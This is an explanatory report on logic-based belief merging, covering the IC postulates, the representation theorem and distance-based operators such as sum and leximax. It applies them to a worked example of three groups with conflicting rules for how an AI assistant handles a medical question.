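# Logic-based belief merging as a model for combining several groups' written rules for AI

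## What does it mean to merge several groups' rules?

Belief merging combines several sets of logical formulas, which may contradict one another, into one consistent set. It is a branch of knowledge representation, the field of computer science that studies how to write information in a form a machine can reason with. Creignou, Papini and colleagues (2014), in *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic*, describe the aim as making the most of what the sources provide without favoring any of them. The sources of these formulas may be experts, databases or sensors. They may also be people who want different things, so the method might apply to the newer problem of combining rules that several groups have written for the same AI assistant.

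Several groups can each write consistent rules that contradict one another when combined. For example, one group wants the assistant to answer medical questions in full without warnings, while another wants it to withhold the details, warn the user and recommend a doctor. An assistant cannot do both, so someone has to decide which rules to keep. If the groups have not agreed on a procedure beforehand, whoever edits the final draft decides. Belief merging offers procedures for making this decision, and the groups could inspect the properties of those procedures before they know whose rules will be kept. No published work appears to have applied these procedures to the rules of an AI system.

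### AI constitutions

In AI, a constitution is a written set of principles or rules that should govern how a model behaves. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines it minimally as a description of the values and behavior that someone intends for an AI system. Carlsmith helped write such a document at the AI company Anthropic, though the talk expresses personal views, and thinks the choice of word matters little. OpenAI calls its document a "model spec". In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. Developers can show a constitution to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important.

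Anthropic published its current constitution for the AI model Claude on January 21, 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". It is a long prose document that generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but it does discuss warnings, referrals and medical answers. It gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a narrow rule that could teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It also lists unnecessary warnings as a fault, along with poor answers to medical questions that result from excessive caution. But where a human life is at risk, under the constitution Claude should by default refer the user to emergency services or provide basic safety information, regardless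 of instructions from the business deploying it.

A single company can weigh these considerations against each other in the text it writes, but several independent groups would probably write rules that clash, because each has its own view of where caution becomes paternalism.

### Letters, formulas and models

To merge such rules by logic, one first has to state them in logic. The standard framework uses propositional logic, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review it in full. Its smallest unit is a letter, which stands for a statement that is either true or false. Three letters will do for an assistant that receives a medical question:

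- a: the assistant answers in detail
- w: the assistant adds a warning
- r: the assistant refers the user to a professional

Connectives turn letters into formulas. The formula ¬a means "not a", a ∧ w means "a and w", a ∨ w means "a or w, or both", and r → w means "if r, then w". This last formula, which logicians call a material implication, is false only when r is true and w is false. An assistant that makes no referral therefore satisfies r → w whether or not it adds a warning.

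An interpretation assigns true or false to every letter. We can write it as three digits, in the order a, w, r, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, 110 means the assistant answers in detail and adds a warning but makes no referral. Three letters allow eight interpretations, and n letters allow 2ⁿ. An interpretation that makes a formula true is called a model of that formula. This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI models. The formula ¬a ∧ w has two models, 010 and 011. A formula with no models, such as a ∧ ¬a, is inconsistent.

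A base is the finite set of formulas that states one group's rules. Its models are the interpretations that make all of its formulas true. A group that wants a detailed answer, and a warning with every detailed answer, has the base {a, a → w}, whose models are 110 and 111. A profile is the collection of all the groups' bases. It can contain the same base more than once, because two groups can write identical rules and the number of groups behind a rule may matter.

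An integrity constraint, written μ, is a formula that the merged result must satisfy whatever the groups want. It can express a law, a budget or a fact of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council that may build a playground and a library on a site but not a playground and a parking lot. A constraint can also make compatible bases conflict. In a small case adapted from Creignou and colleagues, one source holds p, the other holds q, and μ rules out having both. Two standard operators return "p or q, but not both", which is consistent and treats the sources alike but leaves open which of p and q to give up.

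A merging operator is a function that takes a profile E and a constraint μ and returns one merged base. Konieczny and Pino Pérez write the result as Δμ(E).

### Reading a base as a set of acceptable behaviors

A rule states how a group wants the assistant to behave, although the name "belief merging" suggests statements about how the world is. A group that writes down a wants the assistant to answer in detail and is not reporting that it does. The models of a group's base are therefore the ways of behaving that the group accepts in a given kind of case, for instance when a user describes a lasting symptom and asks what it could be. All other interpretations are ways of behaving that the group rejects.

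The literature allows this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grégoire and Konieczny argued in 2006 that merging operators can also aggregate goals, observations and norms. One of the field's standard examples is already about wishes. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's version, four co-owners of a block of flats disagree about whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, under the constraint that building any two of these will raise the rent significantly. Two of the owners want all three and do not care about the rent, so their bases omit the letter for a rent increase, and each base has one model with the increase and one without.

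A group therefore counts as indifferent to anything its rules don't mention. If its only rule is a, it accepts 100, 101, 110 and 111 equally, with or without warnings and referrals. This is reasonable for co-owners who have thought about the rent, but it may be wrong for a group drafting rules for an AI assistant, which may have left out referrals because nobody thought of them. This reading also sorts behaviors only into acceptable and unacceptable, without representing duties, permissions or exceptions separately.

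### Three groups and one constraint

In a small fictional case, three groups write rules for how an assistant should answer the question about a lasting symptom.

Groups 1 and 2 want a detailed answer, no warning and no referral. Each has the base {a, ¬w, ¬r}, whose only model is 100. Group 3 wants a warning and a referral but no detailed answer. Its base is {¬a, w, r}, whose only model is 011. The constraint μ is r → w, so any referral must come with a warning. A regulator might require this so that users learn why they are being referred.

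| Interpretation | What the assistant does | Satisfies r → w? | Groups that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none of the three | yes | none |
| 001 | referral only | no | none |
| 010 | warning only | yes | none |
| 011 | warning and referral | yes | group 3 |
| 100 | detailed answer only | yes | groups 1 and 2 |
| 101 | detailed answer and referral | no | none |
| 110 | detailed answer and warning | yes | none |
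| 111 | all three | yes | none |

Every group's preferred behavior satisfies the constraint μ, so the conflict is entirely between the groups. It is also as large as possible, because 100 and 011 differ on all three letters. Four more interpretations satisfy μ, although no group asked for them. Some of these look like compromises. For example, 110 would give groups 1 and 2 their detailed answer and group 3 its warning. One could argue for 100, since two of the three groups want exactly that, or for something in between, since 100 goes against group 3 on every point. Different merging operators select different outcomes here.

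### Union, voting and revision

A simpler idea is to put all the rules on one list. The union of the three bases is {a, ¬a, w, ¬w, r, ¬r}, which has no model. In classical logic every formula follows from an inconsistent set, so the list would justify any behavior. The groups could shorten it to a maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent selection that would become inconsistent if any other formula from the list were added. But the list doesn't record which groups wrote each rule. It contains a and ¬a once each, although two groups wanted a and only one wanted ¬a. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call methods of this kind "combination" and reserve "merging" for methods that take into account how the formulas are distributed among the sources.

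Voting on each letter separately does take into account how many groups favour each choice. In the example it gives 100, which satisfies μ, because groups 1 and 2 outvote group 3 on all three letters. With this constraint and an odd number of groups, the result always satisfies μ, because every group that respects r → w and votes for r also votes for w, so a majority for r means a majority for w. This can fail with a slightly more complex constraint. Suppose μ requires a warning only when the assistant both answers in detail and makes a referral, (a ∧ r) → w, and the three groups want 111, 100 and 001. Each group respects the constraint, but two want a, two want r and only one wants w. The vote therefore produces 101, a detailed answer and a referral without the required warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern in court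 verdicts in 1986, and it is now called the doctrinal paradox. A merging operator cannot produce such an outcome, because its result has to satisfy μ.

Belief revision, which is related to merging but older, starts from a single base and a new piece of information that takes precedence over it. For example, someone who believes that an acquaintance has no children, and then hears the acquaintance mention having a child, gives up the old belief and whatever depended on it. An AI company would face the same task if its rules were {a, ¬w, ¬r} and a new law required a warning. It would follow the law and drop its rule against warnings, but it could keep the other two rules. Merging is for several groups with equal standing, where no group's rules take precedence as the law does here.

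Merging and revision are nonetheless close mathematically. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that any operator meeting their conditions for merging becomes a revision operator when the profile contains only one base, with the constraint μ in the role of the new information. So although merging treats the groups as equals, μ takes precedence over all of them, and whoever writes it decides some questions before the merge begins.

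### Where the method came from

The first work on merging, in the early 1990s, combined knowledge bases by taking their union. Where the union was inconsistent, Baral and co-authors (1991, 1992) selected its maximal consistent subsets, an idea that Ginsberg had applied to inconsistent theories in 1986. The outcome could change when a source phrased the same content differently, for example as one formula a ∧ b instead of the two formulas a and b. Revesz (1993) and Liberatore and Schaerf (1995) studied what they called arbitration, which was meant for cases such as two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other, where the result should keep as much as possible of both accounts. Liberatore and Schaerf's proposal worked for only two bases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as its main limitation.

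None of these methods could reflect the view of a majority. Lin and Mendelzon, whose papers on merging date from 1996 to 1999, were the first to state a majority condition. They were inspired by majority rule in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In 1998 Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed a new set of conditions and distinguished two kinds of operator. Majority operators minimize the groups' total dissatisfaction, while arbitration operators are designed to spread it evenly. In papers of 1999 and 2002 they added integrity constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as the standard framework for belief merging. The framework centers on nine conditions, the IC postulates, which every merging operator under constraints should satisfy.

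## What conditions should a fair merge satisfy?

The nine IC postulates restrict how a merge may depend on the groups' rules, on the wording and on the constraint, but they do not determine a single result. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call an operator that satisfies all nine an IC merging operator.

The postulates use a few more symbols. φ ⊨ ψ ("φ entails ψ") means every model of φ is also a model of ψ, and φ ≡ ψ means the two have the same models. ⋀E is the conjunction of all the bases in the profile E, so it contains everything the groups wrote. E₁ ⊔ E₂ is the profile that combines the bases of E₁ and E₂, keeping duplicates.

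The medical question can serve as a test case. Groups 1 and 2 accept only 100 (a detailed answer and nothing else), group 3 accepts only 011 (a warning and a referral), and μ is r → w. The postulates come from the literature, but their application to this case is original to this report.

### The constraint holds and the merge never fails

- IC0: Δμ(E) ⊨ μ
- IC1: If μ is consistent, then Δμ(E) is consistent.

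IC0 formally requires the merged result to satisfy the integrity constraint, which excludes 001 and 101 in the example. IC1 requires the result to allow at least one way of behaving if the constraint itself allows one. Groups that merge their rules for an AI assistant under such a constraint therefore cannot end in deadlock, however much their drafts conflict, although the result may leave several behaviors open.

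A group may also want something that the constraint forbids. The base {a, ¬w, r} has the single model 101, a referral without the required warning. Existing operators still take account of models that violate the constraint, so this base could pull the result towards a detailed answer. Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief base rationalization for propositional merging*, argue that this does not suit every case, especially when the constraint encodes physical laws, and that in such cases the operator should adjust the bases to the constraint during the merge. A legal constraint seems different, because a group can know that the law forbids its preferred behavior and still want as much of it as the law allows.

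### Compatible rules all survive

- IC2: If ⋀E is consistent with μ, then Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ.

When the groups' rules and the constraint can all be satisfied together, the merge keeps every rule and adds only the constraint. Suppose one group writes only a and another writes only a → w. The result must have exactly the models 110 and 111. In both, the assistant answers in detail and adds a warning, and they differ only in whether it makes a referral. The two bases together entail w, though neither does alone. Schwind and Marquis (2018), in *On Consensus in Belief Merging*, treat this as a fundamental expectation of merging, because sources that do not conflict should provide at least as much information together as each does alone.

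For rules, IC2 prevents needless compromise, since weakening compatible rules would overrule every group without benefiting anyone. But silence counts as indifference, so if one group wrote a rule on referrals and the others forgot to consider the topic, IC2 includes that rule in full. The groups would have to look for such gaps before merging.

IC2 does not apply if even one group dissents, so it does not directly constrain the merge of all three groups. It does require that merging groups 1 and 2 without group 3 give 100.

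### Only meaning counts

- IC3: If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂).

Two profiles are equivalent if their bases can be paired so that both bases in each pair have the same models. Group 1 could replace its three rules with the single formula a ∧ ¬(w ∨ r), and the merge would have to stay the same. No group gains influence by stating a rule five times or by breaking it into many small ones. The pairing also does not depend on who wrote which base, so the result would not change if a large company and a small charity exchanged drafts.

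Drafters of a constitution use order, emphasis, examples and reasons to show what matters most to them. A drawback of IC3 is that none of this affects the merge unless it changes the models of the base. One group may also mean a and w as a package, so that a detailed answer without a warning would be worse than no answer. Another group may mean them as two separate wishes and be glad to get either. If the first group writes {a ∧ w} and the second writes {a, w}, IC3 requires the operator to treat the two bases identically. Operators that work on the written formulas can give different results for these bases, but for that reason they generally violate IC3.

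### No favoritism between two bases

- IC4: If K₁ ⊨ μ and K₂ ⊨ μ, then Δμ({K₁, K₂}) ∧ K₁ is consistent if and only if Δμ({K₁, K₂}) ∧ K₂ is consistent.

When two groups merge bases that both respect the constraint, the result can contain something acceptable to one group only if it also contains something acceptable to the other. For groups 1 and 3, the merge can return both 100 and 011, or only behaviors that neither group asked for, such as 110, but it cannot return 100 alone. The condition is limited to bases that respect the constraint because the result cannot include anything from a base that breaks it outright. Without this limit, if one group's base broke the constraint, everything acceptable to the other group would be excluded too.

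Of the postulates, IC4 comes closest to fairness in the everyday sense, but it protects a group only when two bases are merged. If groups 1 and 2 side against group 3, IC4 alone does not prevent groups 1 and 2 from getting everything they want. IC4 also sets no requirement for how much of the result each group accepts, so a result can satisfy it even if one group accepts only one of the behaviors in it and the other accepts nearly all of them.

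### Agreement between subgroups carries over

- IC5: Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂)
- IC6: If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, then Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂).

Suppose groups on two continents first merge their rules separately, under the same constraint, and then all merge together. If a behavior is in both separate results, IC5 requires the joint merge to select it. If there is at least one such behavior, IC6 requires the joint merge to select nothing else. Together, these conditions prevent the joint merge from overturning what the separate merges agreed on.

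We can apply these postulates to the three groups by considering group 2 separately from groups 1 and 3. By IC2, group 2 alone gives 100. By IC4, the merge of groups 1 and 3 contains either both 100 and 011 or neither. If it contains both, the two results have only 100 in common, so IC5 and IC6 make 100 the result for all three groups. If it contains neither, the two results have nothing in common and the outcome remains open.

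So if an operator resolves a conflict between two groups by allowing either group's rules, it must adopt the majority's rules in full once a third group joins one side. An operator can produce a compromise among three groups only if it already produces one between two.

IC6 is the most disputed of the nine conditions. Schwind and Marquis point out that many operators of interest fail it, and that it is very restrictive because it applies to the merged results of whole subgroups, not just to individual bases. A weaker version requires only that the joint result lie within what at least one of the two subgroups selected.

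### Stricter constraints

Let μ₃ be the conjunction μ₁ ∧ μ₂, so that μ₂ is a further requirement on top of μ₁.

- IC7: Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δμ₃(E)
- IC8: If Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ is consistent, then Δμ₃(E) ⊨ Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂.

Suppose that a merge under r → w returned 000 and 110, and that a new law then requires a warning in every answer. IC7 requires the new result to include 110, and IC8 requires it to include nothing else. But if the original merge returned only 100, which violates the new law, neither postulate applies, and the merge has to be recomputed from the groups' bases.

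A developer could use this when deploying one assistant in several countries. Where local law is stricter, the developer could remove the unlawful behaviors from the merged rules without repeating the merge, as long as at least one behavior remains. Theories of rational choice contain a similar principle, that an option chosen from a long menu is still chosen from a shorter menu that includes it. However, Schwind and Marquis think IC8 may be too strong, because it corresponds to a belief revision postulate that some useful revision operators violate.

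### Majority and arbitration

Operators that satisfy all nine postulates can treat minorities very differently, and two further postulates distinguish between these operators. In the majority postulate, E₂ⁿ stands for n copies of the profile E₂.

- Maj: For some n, Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E₂).

Under the majority postulate, a view prevails if enough groups share it. Enough groups with the base {a, ¬w, ¬r} would make 100 the merged result despite group 3. The postulate does not fix the number, which could be two or two hundred, so it does not settle the case of two groups against one. It also does not define what counts as a separate group, although the outcome may depend on whether five offices of one organization submit one base or five.

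The arbitration postulate favors middle positions. Here ν stands for μ₁ ↔ ¬μ₂, which is true when exactly one of the two constraints is true, and λ stands for μ₁ ∨ μ₂.

- Arb: If Δμ₁(K₁) ≡ Δμ₂(K₂), Δν({K₁, K₂}) ≡ ν, and neither μ₁ nor μ₂ entails the other, then Δλ({K₁, K₂}) ≡ Δμ₁(K₁).

For example, suppose group 1 wants 100 but has to choose between 110 and 011. It takes 110, which at least includes the detailed answer. Group 3 wants 011 but has to choose between 110 and 100, and it takes 110 because of the warning. The two groups together cannot decide between 011 and 100. Arb then requires that they get 110 when all three options are available.

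This argument uses preferences that the groups' bases do not contain. Group 1 rejects both 110 and 011, but its base does not rank one below the other. The operator supplies that ranking, for instance by counting the letters on which each behavior differs from 100. If an operator treats all rejected behaviors as equally bad, the conditions for applying Arb are never met in this case. Konieczny and Pino Pérez show that such an operator can satisfy both Maj and Arb, so the two families overlap.

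The nine postulates are compatible with both families, so groups writing rules for an AI model would have to choose between them. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) describes the options as satisfying the group as a whole and satisfying each member as far as possible.

### Every such operator is a ranking

Konieczny and Pino Pérez's representation theorem describes all the operators that satisfy the nine postulates. Each of them assigns to every profile E a ranking ≤E of all interpretations from best to worst, with ties allowed. The models of the merged base are the best-ranked interpretations among those that satisfy μ:

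mod(Δμ(E)) = min(mod(μ), ≤E)

Here mod(φ) is the set of models of φ. The rankings for different profiles have to fit together, and an assignment of rankings that does so is called syncretic. It meets these conditions:

- Interpretations that every base accepts tie for first place, and all others rank below them.
- Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
- In the ranking for two bases, every model of one base has a model of the other that ranks at least as high.
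- If E₁ and E₂ both rank ω at least as high as ω′, so does E₁ ⊔ E₂. If one of them ranks ω strictly higher, so does E₁ ⊔ E₂.

The last condition resembles the Pareto principle in economics and social choice theory, under which a group should prefer an option if some members prefer it and none object.

The theorem holds in both directions, so a merge that selects the best allowed interpretations under a suitable family of rankings satisfies IC0 to IC8. The selected interpretations satisfy μ, which gives IC0. If μ has a model, the selection is never empty, because a finite set always has a best-ranked member. This gives IC1. The ranking depends on the profile and not on μ, so tightening the constraint only removes candidates. Any of the best that remain are still the best, as IC7 and IC8 require. The listed conditions on the rankings give IC2 to IC6.

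Conversely, we can recover the ranking from the operator by comparing two interpretations at a time. For any ω and ω′, we use a constraint that allows only these two, and we rank ω at least as high as ω′ if the result includes ω. IC0 and IC1 guarantee that the result includes at least one of them, so every pair is comparable.

IC7 and IC8 exclude cycles in the ranking. Suppose that ω₁ ranks at least as high as ω₂, and ω₂ at least as high as ω₃, and let the constraint allow all three. If the result contains ω₂, it must also contain ω₁, by IC8 applied to the narrower choice between ω₁ and ω₂. The result cannot be ω₃ alone, because IC8 would then exclude ω₂ from the choice between ω₂ and ω₃. So the result contains ω₁, and by IC7 it still does when only ω₁ and ω₃ are allowed, which means that ω₁ ranks at least as high as ω₃. A similar argument shows that, under any constraint, the operator returns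 exactly the best-ranked interpretations.

With three letters there are eight interpretations and 28 pairs, so 28 questions, one per pair, would show how an operator ranks every possible behavior for a given profile. Groups could inspect this ranking before they commit and see which behavior would come next if a law later forbids the first choice.

In the example, the theorem also implies that 100 and 011 must tie for groups 1 and 3 alone, because each group's base has only one model and each of these models must rank at least as high as the other. Group 2 ranks 100 strictly above 011, so pooling all three groups puts 100 above 011. No operator that satisfies the nine postulates can therefore select 011, group 3's preferred behavior, while the constraint permits 100. But the postulates do not determine whether the result is 100 or a compromise. The sum operator, which minimizes total distance,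 and the leximax operator, which gives priority to the worst-served group, both satisfy all nine postulates but give different results for this profile.

### Unanimity

*Disjunctive Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2009) distinguishes two readings of unanimity, a requirement that seems uncontroversial. One is unanimity about models, and the other is unanimity about formulas.

Unanimity about models requires the result to include every allowed interpretation that all the bases accept, which IC2 already guarantees. This requirement does not constrain the merge of the three groups' rules, because no behavior is acceptable to all three.

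Unanimity about formulas requires that the merged base entail every formula that all the bases entail, provided that at least one base is consistent with μ. This goes beyond the nine postulates. The groups in the example disagree on every letter, but their bases still share some consequences. One is ¬(a ∧ w), which means that the assistant never gives both a detailed answer and a warning. Groups 1 and 2 entail this because they reject warnings, and group 3 entails it because it rejects detailed answers. Counting this as agreement excludes 110, the obvious compromise, although no group need object to the combination itself.

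Everaere and colleagues prove that unanimity about formulas is equivalent to a simpler condition, the disjunction property, in which ⋁E stands for the disjunction of all the bases:

- Disj: If ⋁E is consistent with μ, then Δμ(E) ⊨ ⋁E.

Disj limits the result to behaviors that at least one group accepts, if the constraint allows any such behavior. In the example, this leaves 100 and 011. The nine postulates already exclude 011, so adding Disj forces the result to be 100.

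Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the appeal of Disj with the example of doctors who recommend different treatments for a patient, where choosing one treatment is better than mixing them. Rules for an AI assistant can be similar. The behavior 000, with no detailed answer, no warning and no referral, lies between the groups' positions if one counts letters, but it would leave the user with nothing, and Disj excludes it. Disj also excludes 110, which many people would consider a sensible middle course. Because the condition does not distinguish useful mixtures from useless ones, the groups might do better to forbid useless behaviors through μ.

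Disj is independent of the nine postulates. Some operators satisfy both, and others satisfy only one or neither. Everaere and colleagues show that adding ⋁E to the constraint to obtain Disj can make an operator fail IC1, IC5 and IC6. An IC merging operator satisfies Disj when it ranks every interpretation that satisfies at least one base above every interpretation that satisfies none.

### Consensus

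Schwind and Marquis propose a condition for sources that are reluctant to give up what they hold:

- CO: For every base K in E, if K is consistent with μ, then K is consistent with Δμ(E).

In one example, three travelers in Paris disagree about where Gare St Lazare station is. Alice thinks it is in the north and west of the city. Bob thinks it is in the south and more than half an hour from the airport, while Charlie thinks it is in the north and within half an hour of the airport. The sum operator returns "north and west", which contradicts Bob. CO requires a weaker result that none of the three has to reject, such as that the station is in the west and is not both in the south and within half an hour of the airport.

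For the three groups, CO requires the result to contain both 100 and 011. The nine postulates exclude 011, so no operator can satisfy both them and CO. Schwind and Marquis prove that IC2 and IC6 are enough to cause the conflict, and they would rather give up IC6. CO also conflicts with the combination of IC2 and the majority postulate. An operator that satisfies CO, IC0 and IC8 preserves little of what the sources contributed when they disagree. One such operator returns everything that at least one base accepts.

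Travelers left with such a weak result remain uncertain until they look at a map. But an assistant whose merged rules allow both 100 and 011 still has to answer the user, and no later observation will show which behavior was correct. The developer or the AI model then has to choose, and group 3 may never see its preferred behavior in practice.

### Beliefs, goals and truth

Whether belief-merging postulates suit rules depends on what a merge is for. Konieczny and Pino Pérez hold that the postulates are sensible for goals as well as beliefs, partly because nobody had proposed other merging postulates that would separate the two. This is weak support, since researchers may not have looked for such postulates. Applying the postulates to the example gives somewhat better support, because IC0 to IC8 can all be read as conditions on choosing among behaviors, and none refers to truth.

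Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) distinguish two purposes of merging in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*. On the synthesis view, a merge should produce the belief base that best represents what the sources hold. On the epistemic view, it should come as close as possible to the true state of the world. For example, someone merging several witnesses' accounts of an accident might want a fair summary of their statements or might want to know what happened.

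Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument that combining opinions can reveal the truth. It assumes a question with two possible answers and jurors who judge independently, each with the same probability above one half of being right. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 percent. Later versions relax the assumptions, for example by requiring the jurors' average reliability, rather than each juror's, to exceed one half.

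A belief base can accept several interpretations at once. A source whose base accepts every interpretation never excludes the true one, but it provides no information. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* therefore requires that each source be more likely to accept the true interpretation than to accept any particular false one. With enough independent sources that have the same probabilities, more sources will almost certainly accept the true interpretation than any false one. In simulations with seven true-or-false variables, which give 128 interpretations, each source accepted the true interpretation 90 percent of the time. When each source accepted each false one 60 percent of the time, about 40 sources were enough to identify the true one with a probability above 90 percent. When that rate was 80 percent, it took about 230 sources.

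The paper turns this into a truth-tracking postulate, which requires the probability that the merge returns exactly the true interpretation to approach 1 as the number of such sources grows. Some IC merging operators satisfy it, but others, including the sum operator based on Hamming distance, do not, so the postulate is independent of the nine IC postulates.

In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, Gierasimczuk and Skafte (2026) study agents who each receive part of the evidence about one actual world. They show that, with one method of revising and merging beliefs, the agents can together learn whatever a single agent with all the evidence could learn.

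All of this assumes that there is a truth to find. If group 3 wants a warning and group 1 does not, neither is mistaken about a correct wish that exists independently of them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez conclude that the notion of a "true goal" makes little sense, so truth-tracking distinguishes belief merging from goal merging. Someone who thinks there is an objectively right way for an AI assistant to behave could reject this conclusion. They would still have to show that the groups judge independently and tend towards the right answer, which is doubtful if the groups rely on the same experts and public debate.

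The difference affects how one can justify the postulates. In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2020) treat each base as a distorted signal of the true state and study operators that return the state most likely to have produced the signals. Any such operator satisfies IC0, IC1, IC3, IC7 and IC8, and also IC5 and IC6 if the sources are independent. Only IC2 and IC4 do not follow. This makes sense for evidence, because witnesses can agree and all be mistaken, and one witness can be more reliable than another.

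Groups that merge rules cannot use this justification for the other seven postulates, because their bases are not signals of a true rule. But they have a direct reason to want IC2 and IC4. A group can reasonably object if a merge discards rules that nobody opposed or favors one of two equal parties, even if there is no true rule to find. The case for the postulates therefore has to rest on what the groups owe one another, and the groups could dispute it separately for each postulate.

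Many disagreements about rules are partly disagreements about facts. Group 3 may want a warning because it believes that warnings lead more people to see a doctor in time, while group 1 may believe that users ignore them. Because this question has a true answer, the groups could merge their beliefs about the effects of warnings, or test them, before merging their rules. Any remaining disagreement would then be about what they want the assistant to do. Whether duties and permissions behave like goals is a separate question.

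## How do distance-based operators compute a merged result?

The representation theorem shows that a ranking lies behind every operator that satisfies the nine postulates, but it doesn't supply one. Distance-based operators build their ranking by measuring how far each interpretation is from what the groups accept. As Konieczny and Pino Pérez define them, they work in four steps:

1. Choose a distance d(ω, ω′) between interpretations. It must be the same in both directions, and it must be 0 if and only if the two interpretations are identical.
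2. Find the distance from each interpretation to each base, which is the distance to the nearest model of that base: d(ω, K) = min d(ω, ω′), where ω′ ranges over the models of K.
3. Combine the distances to all the bases with an aggregation function f: d(ω, E) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)).
4. Among the interpretations that satisfy μ, keep those with the smallest d(ω, E). These are the models of the merged base.

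The aggregation function must not fall when one of the distances rises. It must give 0 if and only if every distance is 0, and it must leave a single distance unchanged. The requirement about 0 ensures IC2, because an interpretation that every base accepts then ranks ahead of any that some base rejects.

The published papers do not treat the medical question, so the results for it below are new calculations.

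### Two distances and the nearest model

The Hamming distance is the number of letters on which two interpretations differ. For example, 110 (a detailed answer with a warning) is at distance 1 from 100, which groups 1 and 2 want, and at distance 2 from 011, which group 3 wants. The Hamming distance ranks the behaviors that a group rejects by how far they are from what it wants. It also treats all letters as equally important, so for group 1 an unwanted warning counts as much as a missing answer.

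The drastic distance between two interpretations is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. Using it requires no assumption about the importance of letters, but a behavior that departs from a group's wishes on one letter counts as being as bad as one that departs on all three.

Because step 2 uses only the nearest model, some of what a group accepts may not affect the result. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of Mary and Peter, who want to buy a car. Three digits show whether the car is German, expensive and small, in that order. Mary wants 001, a small car that is neither German nor expensive. Peter would accept either 111 or 000. Most merging operators return 001 and 000, as they would if Peter had asked only for 000, because 111 is further from Mary's wish.

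Confluence operators, a related family, merge every combination of individual models separately and then pool the results. In this example, one such operator adds 011 and 101, which lie between 001 and 111. Konieczny and Pino Pérez recommend these operators when a base describes wishes that are imperfectly known or may become narrower, as when a group accepts two different packages of rules and has yet to choose between them.

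### Five ways to combine the distances

The sum operator adds the distances to the bases, and the maximum operator takes the largest of them. Leximax sorts the distances from largest to smallest and compares the resulting lists entry by entry, as a dictionary compares words. The list with the smaller entry at the first difference wins, so the worst-served base counts first, then the next worst, and so on. Leximin sorts the distances from smallest to largest before comparing them in the same way, so the best-served base counts first. (In welfare economics, "leximin" usually means the opposite priority, for the worst off.)

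Quota operators only count how many bases accept each interpretation. If μ allows any interpretations that every base accepts, the operators return exactly those. Otherwise they return every allowed interpretation that at least k bases accept, where the groups fix k in advance.

For the three groups and the constraint r → w, the Hamming distances are as follows:

| Interpretation | Distances to groups 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Maximum | Leximax list | Leximin list | Groups that accept it |
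|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 2 |
| 000 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 1 |

Each operator keeps the interpretations with the best entry in its column:

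| Operator | Models of the merged base | Satisfies all nine postulates in general? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | yes |
| Maximum | 000, 010, 110, 111 | no |
| Leximax | 000, 110 | yes |
| Leximin | 100 | yes |
| Quota of 1 | 011, 100 | no |
| Quota of 2 | 100 | no |
| Quota of 3 | none | no |

The sum operator returns the majority's rules in full. The maximum operator returns every behavior that no group asked for, and leximax returns two of those behaviors.

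### Why the maximum and the quotas fail

Any distance and aggregation function that meet the basic requirements yield an operator that satisfies IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8. According to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, the operator also satisfies the other four postulates if the aggregation function has three further properties. Symmetry means that the order of the bases makes no difference. Composition means that if one list of distances is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same distance is added to both. Decomposition, the converse, means that if one list is at least as good after the addition, it was at least as good before.

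Sum, leximax and leximin have all three properties. The maximum lacks decomposition because it ignores differences between smaller distances when a larger one is present. For example, a distance of 1 is better than a distance of 2, but if a distance of 3 is added to each, the maximum is 3 in both cases.

This matters when a new group could break a tie. Suppose merging the rules of groups 1 and 3 with the maximum operator returns 000, 010, 110 and 111, each at a maximum distance of 2. A fourth group then joins with the single rule ¬w. Under μ it accepts 000 and 100, so the two sides have only 000 in common, and IC6 requires the joint merge to return only 000. But the fourth group is at most one letter away from each of the four candidates, so their maximum distances stay at 2 and the operator still returns all four. Leximax also compares the remaining distances and returns 000.

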